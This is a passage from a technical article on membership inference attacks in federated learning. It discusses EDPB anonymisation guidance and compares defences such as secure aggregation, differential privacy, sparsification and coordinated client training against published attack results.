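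The EDPB gives membership inference as an example of what may be possible in realistic scenarios, and also cites Zhang and colleagues. It can consistently do both, because an attack that fails to prove to a judge that a model trained on a particular text can still show that the risk to people in the data is more than insignificant. The standard protects every individual, so the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate is also more relevant than average accuracy.

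The EDPB recommends in its opinion that regulators check whether a developer has documented the ratio of training data to parameters and its effect on the model. This ratio is relevant to overparameterised models, although the effective dimension would be a better guide than the parameter count. The EDPB also warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested.

In July 2026 the EDPB published more general draft guidance, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The final version is meant to replace guidance from 2014, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The consultation was due to run until 30 October, according to Lewis Silkin's *Schrödinger's data* (2026).

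The draft treats membership inference as a possible privacy violation in its own right. In one example, someone works out that Alex was in a supposedly anonymous dataset about a rowing club, and so learns that Alex belongs to the club. To count as a violation, the inference must be about an identifiable person, be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, and depend on the data in question rather than on general knowledge. One way to check the last condition is to produce the data again without that person and see whether the inference still works.

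This check removes everything relating to the person, including any second photograph of the same patient. The draft's definition of a "record" can also include several photographs of one person. The legal question is therefore closer to the one Suri and colleagues study than to the usual membership game. A hospital could run the check on its own updates, but an outsider can't make that comparison.

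The EDPB doesn't require certainty or set a minimum percentage. The attacker needs enough confidence to single people out and treat them differently, and success against one person is enough. In another of the draft's examples, an attacker correctly infers one employee's salary from a company's data but can't tell which employee it belongs to, and the EDPB doesn't count this as a violation. An insurer whose positives are right 35% of the time falls somewhere between these cases, because it can't tell which flagged customers are members but could still charge all of them more.

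Failing this test means the data needs further analysis, not that it is automatically personal. The answer can depend on who holds the data. An update might be personal data for a server operator who can get hold of patients' records, and anonymous for one who can't. But if the second operator is reasonably likely to pass the update to someone who can identify the patients, it becomes personal data for that operator too.

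EU lawmakers may still change the definition of personal data. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a "relative" concept of personal data to the GDPR. MLex reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged member states not to adopt it because it would narrow the law's protection. They had set out their position in a joint opinion of 10 February 2026, which the National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) describes.

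## Defences, and which step of the attack each one breaks

The cosine attack needs one client's update, a trace of the target record in that update, and a target gradient that aligns with the trace. A defence can mix the update with other clients' updates, add enough noise to hide the trace, or change the training so that the target's gradient aligns less closely with the trace. Only noise gives a guarantee against future attacks, but it can greatly reduce the model's accuracy.

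### Hiding the single update

Secure aggregation gives the server the sum of the clients' updates without revealing any individual update. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a long list of random numbers. One client adds the list to its update and the other subtracts it. Each update the server receives looks random, but the lists cancel in the sum.

The server can still run the cosine attack on the sum. If $K$ clients hold $n$ records each, the sum contains $Kn$ gradients, so the separation between members and non-members falls from $\sqrt{d/n}$ to

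$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{Kn}}.$$

For clients with 1,000 records each and an effective dimension of a million, this gives:

| Clients in the sum | Separation | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 100 | 3.2 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.8% |

Summing alone therefore gives ten hospitals little protection if gradients really vary in a million directions. With an effective dimension of 10,000, it would reduce the separation for the same ten hospitals to 1. Only the total number of records matters, however the clients divide them. The glioblastoma federation had 6,314 patients, so summing over all of them would leave a separation of about 13 in a million dimensions.

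Summing the clients' updates also hides which client held the record. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this defeats FedMIA, which compares one client's update with the others. But it doesn't protect the patient in the cancer example if every hospital in the group trains only on people with that cancer, because the insurer then learns the diagnosis without knowing the hospital.

An eavesdropper on one link sees only a masked update sent to the server, but it also sees the global model the server sends back. It can subtract one round's model from the next to get the combined update, just as the server can.

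*Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) reports that masking lowered the precision of a membership attack on CIFAR-10 from as much as 70% to about 50%. The attacker in that experiment read a single client's masked model, which looks random by design. The experiment confirms that the masks work but doesn't test what the server can learn from the sum of the clients' models.

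An experiment in *United We Defend* comes closer, because the attacker saw only the combined model of a group of clients. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the share of members that FedMIA found at an FPR of 0.1% fell from 12.4% to 1.5%. The averaged-loss attack found 13.3%, up slightly from 10.5% with individual models. It needs only a model that has learned the record, and the combined model has learned the whole group's records, so the attack doesn't have to look for one gradient among many.

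*Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) finds that secure aggregation gives weak privacy against a passive server within a single round, contrary to the common assumption, because adding other independent updates hides a high-dimensional update poorly. The orthogonal model leads to the same conclusion. If an attacker guesses a client's whole update and compares it with the sum, the separation is $\sqrt{d/K}$, which is 100 for $K = 100$ clients and $d = 10^6$ dimensions. For one record among 1,000 per client, it is 3.2. Secure aggregation therefore hides one record far better than a whole update, and a server that can't guess the rest of a client's data has to detect the single record.

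The server can also combine several rounds. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) works with linear scores, for which the score of a sum of updates equals the sum of the clients' scores. The inner product with the target's gradient is such a score. Suppose clients A and B together score 5 in one round, B and C score 1 in another, and A and C score 4 in a third. If each client's score stays the same across rounds, A's must be 4, B's 1 and C's 0, so A probably holds the record. The paper finds that separating a few such scores gives more accurate membership inference than trying to recover whole updates.

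This works only if the group changes between rounds. If the same ten hospitals take part every time, every sum combines all ten, and the server can't tell them apart. A federation that uses secure aggregation therefore has a reason to keep its groups fixed.

*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows that a server can get around secure aggregation by breaking the protocol, no matter how many clients take part.

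Secure aggregation also leaves the final result unprotected. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) describes a method for institutions to jointly publish a low-dimensional summary of their donors' immune cells. The paper's membership test measures how far a donor's data lie from the published summary, because data that shaped the summary tend to lie closer to it. The test doesn't require any individual update, so hiding the updates can't prevent it.

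### Limiting the trace with noise

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the distribution of what an observer sees. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger privacy. In the usual method, DP-SGD, a client does the following in each step:

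1. Compute the gradient of each record separately.
2. Shorten every gradient longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$. This is called clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $zC$ to every entry of the sum.

The effect on membership inference follows from the geometry. The target record shifts the sum by at most $C$, along the direction of its own gradient. The noise along any single direction has standard deviation $zC$, however many directions there are. Even an attacker who knows every other record and subtracts all their gradients therefore gets a separation of at most

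$$\frac{C}{zC} = \frac{1}{z}.$$

If a record takes part in $T$ rounds with fresh noise in each, the limit is $\sqrt{T}/z$. This doesn't depend on the dimension, so extra parameters can't raise the limit. Shadow data or a better attack can't raise it either, because no computation on the noisy update can add information about the record.

How much the noise harms training does depend on the dimension. With $z = 1$ and a million parameters, the noise has a total length of about $1{,}000C$, while 1,000 orthogonal gradients of length $C$ add up to about $32C$. Training can still work because real gradients share some directions. In the earlier example, where every pair of gradients had a cosine of 0.01, the shared parts of 1,000 gradients add up to $100C$ along one direction, and the noise along that direction is only $C$. The model can therefore learn what the records have in common while the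 noise hides what is specific to any one record. With fewer records, the shared part shrinks and the noise doesn't, so the noise harms training most on small datasets.

The limit also helps to interpret $\varepsilon$. If the whole of training leaks no more than a single noisy release with a given separation, the values for $\delta = 10^{-5}$ are:

| Separation allowed over all rounds | $\varepsilon$ | Highest possible AUC | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | $z$ needed for 300 rounds |
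|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.5% | 35 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 0.76 | 1.8% | 17 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.92 | 14% | 8.7 |
| 16 | 200 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.1 |

The last column assumes that the record takes part in every round. A client needs less noise if it trains on small random batches and keeps secret which records are in them. *Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization* (Tran, Milanova and Patterson, 2026) uses an accounting theorem under which the required noise grows in proportion to the share of records in each batch.

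### Who adds the noise, and to what

Noise protects only against observers who see the data after the noise is added. In FedPower, a method by Tran and colleagues, clients fine-tune a language model, and the server limits the size of their updates, combines them and adds noise as it compresses the result. Three membership attacks on the released model did no better than guessing. But Tran and colleagues aim to protect against people who use the final model, and they assume an honest server and secure channels. The server receives every update before it adds noise, so FedPower offers no protection against a curious server.

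To protect against the server, clients must add the noise before sending their updates. If each of 100 clients adds noise with standard deviation $zC$, the noise in the sum has standard deviation $10zC$, ten times what is needed to protect one client. With secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum, so each client can add noise with standard deviation $zC/10$ and the sum still carries the full $zC$. The guarantee then depends on the cryptography, because a single update with so little noise allows a separation of $10/z$. Clients who collude with the server can also subtract their own noise from the sum.

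The guarantee covers one record, but a person may have several. If a hospital trains on ten photographs of a patient, removing the patient can shift the sum by up to $10C$, and the limit rises to $10/z$ per round. Client-level differential privacy protects all of a client's data. This suits training on phones, where a client is usually one person. For a hospital, it would mean hiding the contribution of all its patients together, which requires far more noise relative to that contribution.

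### Attacks that appear to survive the noise

The abstract of *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* describes ProjRes, the attack that tests whether a text's embedding lies in the span of a layer's gradient, as effective "even under strong differential privacy defenses". The tests used a clipping limit of 1.0 and noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ between 0.01 and 1.5. With per-record clipping and noise on the sum, $\sigma$ equals $z$, and the limit can be compared with the results for BERT-Base on CoLA:

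| Noise $\sigma$ | Separation allowed in one round | Highest possible AUC | ProjRes, batch of 16 | ProjRes, batch of 1 after one epoch | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.863 | 1.000 | 84.1% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.524 | 1.000 | 51.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.507 | 0.495 | 50.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.511 | 0.520 | 55.7% |

ProjRes succeeded only when the noise was too weak for the privacy guarantee to rule out a nearly perfect attack. A $\sigma$ of 0.01 gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 5,400 for a single round, which is too large to count as strong privacy. At $\sigma = 1$, where the guarantee starts to limit how well an attack can do, ProjRes was no better than guessing.

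Other ways of applying the noise don't change this conclusion. If the client clips the whole batch gradient instead of each record's gradient, one record can shift that gradient by up to $2C$, which doubles the allowed separation. If the client adds the noise to the average over 16 texts, each text's share is a sixteenth as large and the limit is lower. Allowing for chance, the measured AUCs are compatible with all of these limits.

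The defence's larger problem is accuracy, which fell from 91.2% without noise to 51.0% at $\sigma = 0.1$, where the guarantee is still worthless. No setting tested gave both a useful model and a meaningful guarantee for batches this small. Larger batches should help, because the shared signal grows with the number of texts.

Early updates leaked more than later ones. For a single text with $\sigma = 0.1$, the AUC was 1.000 after one epoch and 0.550 after 20, probably because gradients shrink as the model fits its data, so the same noise obscures them more.

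Zhu and colleagues describe FedMIA as robust against defences that include noise. They clipped at client level and varied the noise from 0.01 to 0.5. If those values are multiples of the clipping limit, even the strongest setting allows a separation of at least 35 over 300 rounds, so FedMIA's success doesn't conflict with the guarantee here either.

### The genomics challenge

In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a contest in which teams attacked federated models with known privacy settings. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes the entry that ranked first for membership inference on the unprotected models and on those with $\varepsilon = 200$.

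Four clients trained models to predict the seed-coat colour of soybean plants from 125,767 gene variants. For each of 73 records, the attacker had to name the client that had trained on it or conclude that none had. Random assignment would be right about 26% of the time.

The attack queries a client's model and passes the model's outputs to seven small classifiers. Another classifier combines their predictions with the model's loss on the record. This attacker sees no gradients, but it has extra records from the same population and knows the membership list of a colluding client.

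| | No noise | $\varepsilon = 200$ | $\varepsilon = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest records assigned correctly | 53.4% | 38.4% | 24.7% |
| Members found at 1% FPR, combined attack | 46.2% | 30.8% | 0% |
| Members found at 1% FPR, loss-based attack | 92.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Model accuracy in a separate simulation | about 93% | 80–85% | 16–47% |

The two middle rows come from one client's model, tested on 13 members and 103 non-members. The 30.8% is four of the 13 members, identified with at most one false alarm, so the true rate could be very different.

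Without noise, the loss-based attack was much stronger than the combined attack, but at $\varepsilon = 200$ it failed completely while the combined attack still found four members. Testing only the loss-based attack would have suggested that $\varepsilon = 200$ was safe. The guarantee at that level gave no reason to expect safety, because it allows a separation of about 16.

At $\varepsilon = 10$ neither attack found any members at this FPR. But in the simulation, models with this setting often had an accuracy close to 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four colours, and a model that has learned almost nothing can reveal little about its training data. The simulation ran 50 federated rounds with up to 20 local epochs per round, whereas the contest's models had trained for 100 epochs, so the attack and accuracy figures come from different models.

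An observer who reads updates has more information than this attacker, who used predictions. The results at $\varepsilon = 200$ are therefore better evidence that weak noise can leave a leak than of how large the leak is.

### Making the gradient a poorer guide

Other defences change what the client trains on or sends, without any guarantee.

Sparsification sends only the largest entries of the update. It weakens the cosine attack less than one might expect. If the entries follow a bell curve, the largest 1% hold about 8% of the update's squared length. In the orthogonal model, the separation scales with the square root of that share, so sending only those entries reduces it from 32 to about 9.

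With sampling, the client trains on a random part of its data each round. If it uses a tenth of the data, a member is absent from 90% of the rounds but makes up a larger share of the update when it is present. Averaged over many rounds, the member's cosine with the update falls to about a third of its value without sampling.

With augmentation, the model trains on cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of a picture. With mixup, it trains on blends of two pictures and their labels. The attacker computes the gradient for the original picture, which may point in a rather different direction from the gradient that went into the update. Both methods can also reduce overfitting.

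Zhu and colleagues ran each defence at several strengths and plotted the model's test error against the share of members found at an FPR of 0.1%. They summarise each plot by its hypervolume, the area between the best trade-offs and the worst possible point, where the model is always wrong and the attack finds every member. A smaller hypervolume means a stronger attack.

This measure mixes privacy with accuracy. A defence that stopped an attack completely would have a hypervolume equal to the model's best test accuracy, and no hypervolume can be larger than that. The largest value for any attack under a given defence is therefore a minimum for the model's accuracy. Dividing FedMIA's hypervolume by it gives a rough measure of privacy alone, where 100% would mean that FedMIA found almost nobody:

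| Defence | AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet18, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.270 of 0.361 (75%) | 0.297 of 0.444 (67%) |
| Sparsification | 0.309 of 0.359 (86%) | 0.300 of 0.439 (68%) |
| Mixup | 0.259 of 0.361 (72%) | 0.430 of 0.474 (91%) |
| Sampling | 0.333 of 0.349 (95%) | 0.443 of 0.457 (97%) |
| Augmentation | 0.318 of 0.340 (94%) | 0.569 of 0.583 (98%) |
| Augmentation and sampling | 0.336 of 0.343 (98%) | 0.574 of 0.582 (99%) |

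On ResNet18, augmentation and sampling protected privacy about equally well, and both did much better than noise or sparsification. Augmentation had a far better hypervolume than sampling, mostly because it raised accuracy to at least 58%. Mixup did well on ResNet18 but worst of all on AlexNet, so a test on one network is a poor guide to another.

I would not lean on small differences in this table.

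Under noise, the cosine from one round has a smaller hypervolume than the cosine averaged over rounds (0.304 against 0.342 on AlexNet, and 0.326 against 0.406 on ResNet18). That would make the one-round attack stronger, although averaging should cancel independent noise. The attackers also did not adapt to the defences. Against augmentation, for example, an attacker could average the gradients of several flipped and cropped copies of the target image.

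Sparsification did better against ProjRes, because deleting entries distorts the span the attack relies on. On BERT-Base with CoLA, deleting 90% of the entries cut the attack's AUC for batches of 16 from 1.000 to 0.550 and lowered the model's accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. For a single text the AUC was still 0.954, so a phone user who trains on one message at a time would gain little protection.

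### Clients that defend together

Not every client needs the same protection, and a defence that only some clients use can backfire. *United We Defend* tested this with two defended clients out of ten, using ResNet18 on CIFAR-100. The table gives the share of the defended clients' members that each attack found at an FPR of 0.1%:

| Defence used by two clients | Averaged loss | Averaged cosine | FedMIA with cosine |
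|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 6.4% | 12.4% |
| Sparsification | 12.6% | 10.9% | 20.1% |
| Noise without DP-SGD | 13.8% | 8.8% | 13.7% |
| DP-SGD | 15.6% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Mixup | 12.0% | 4.4% | 16.7% |
| CoFedMID | 2.3% | 2.1% | 3.1% |

DP-SGD nearly eliminated FedMIA's success but made the averaged-loss attack more successful. *United We Defend* explains that defended clients train differently from the rest, so their models respond differently to their own records than to undefended clients' records. This difference most helps an attacker who already knows that some client has the record and wants to know which one. Defended members remained hard to distinguish from records that no client had trained on, which is the comparison the insurer cares about.

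The rise under DP-SGD is consistent with the $\sqrt{T}/z$ limit, which applies when the same record is compared in and out of one client's data. The test instead compares a defended client's records with those of clients that trained without noise.

CoFedMID, the defence that *United We Defend* proposes, has a group of clients coordinate their training. It has three parts:

- **Class partition.** In each round, every client in the group trains only on its records from certain classes. Together the group covers all classes, with as little overlap as possible. On CIFAR-100, each client's allotment shrinks from 50 classes to 20 over the course of training.
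- **Compensation.** From round 10, each client brings back some of the records it left out, choosing those that seem to improve the model most. It trains on them with softened labels so that the model doesn't become too confident about them.
- **Cancelling noise.** Each client adds noise to the last layers of its model. The group chooses the noise so that it adds up to zero when the server combines the models. With two equally large clients, one adds what the other subtracts.

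When half of the ten clients used CoFedMID, FedMIA identified 0.5% of their members, and the model's accuracy dropped by 3 percentage points from 46%. When all ten used it, FedMIA again identified 0.5%, and the drop in accuracy was 4 points. The drop was 16 points when all ten clients used DP-SGD and 21 points when they used mixup.

Most of CoFedMID's protection comes from the class partition. With half of the clients defended, the partition alone cut FedMIA's success from 12.4% to 0.1% and lowered accuracy by 4 points. Compensation restored 2 of those points. Adding the noise changed FedMIA's success from 0.2% to 0.5%, so it gave no protection against that attack. It did lower the AUC of SeqMIA, another attack that follows a client's model over many rounds, from 0.64 to 0.59. CoFedMID therefore works mainly by training on each record less often, as sampling does, with most records taking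 part in about half as many rounds as usual.

The cancelling noise covers only the last 20% of the parameters on CIFAR-100 and the last 1% on CIFAR-10. The cosine attack can work with a single layer, so an attacker who knows the defence could choose a layer with no added noise.

*United We Defend* tests an attacker who knows about the group and attacks its combined model, in which the noise has cancelled. With half of the clients defended, FedMIA's success on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.5% to 5.4%. The paper calls the defence's performance comparable to that against ordinary attacks. The AUC rose only from 0.51 to 0.55, but the adapted attack was about eleven times as successful against the members most at risk.
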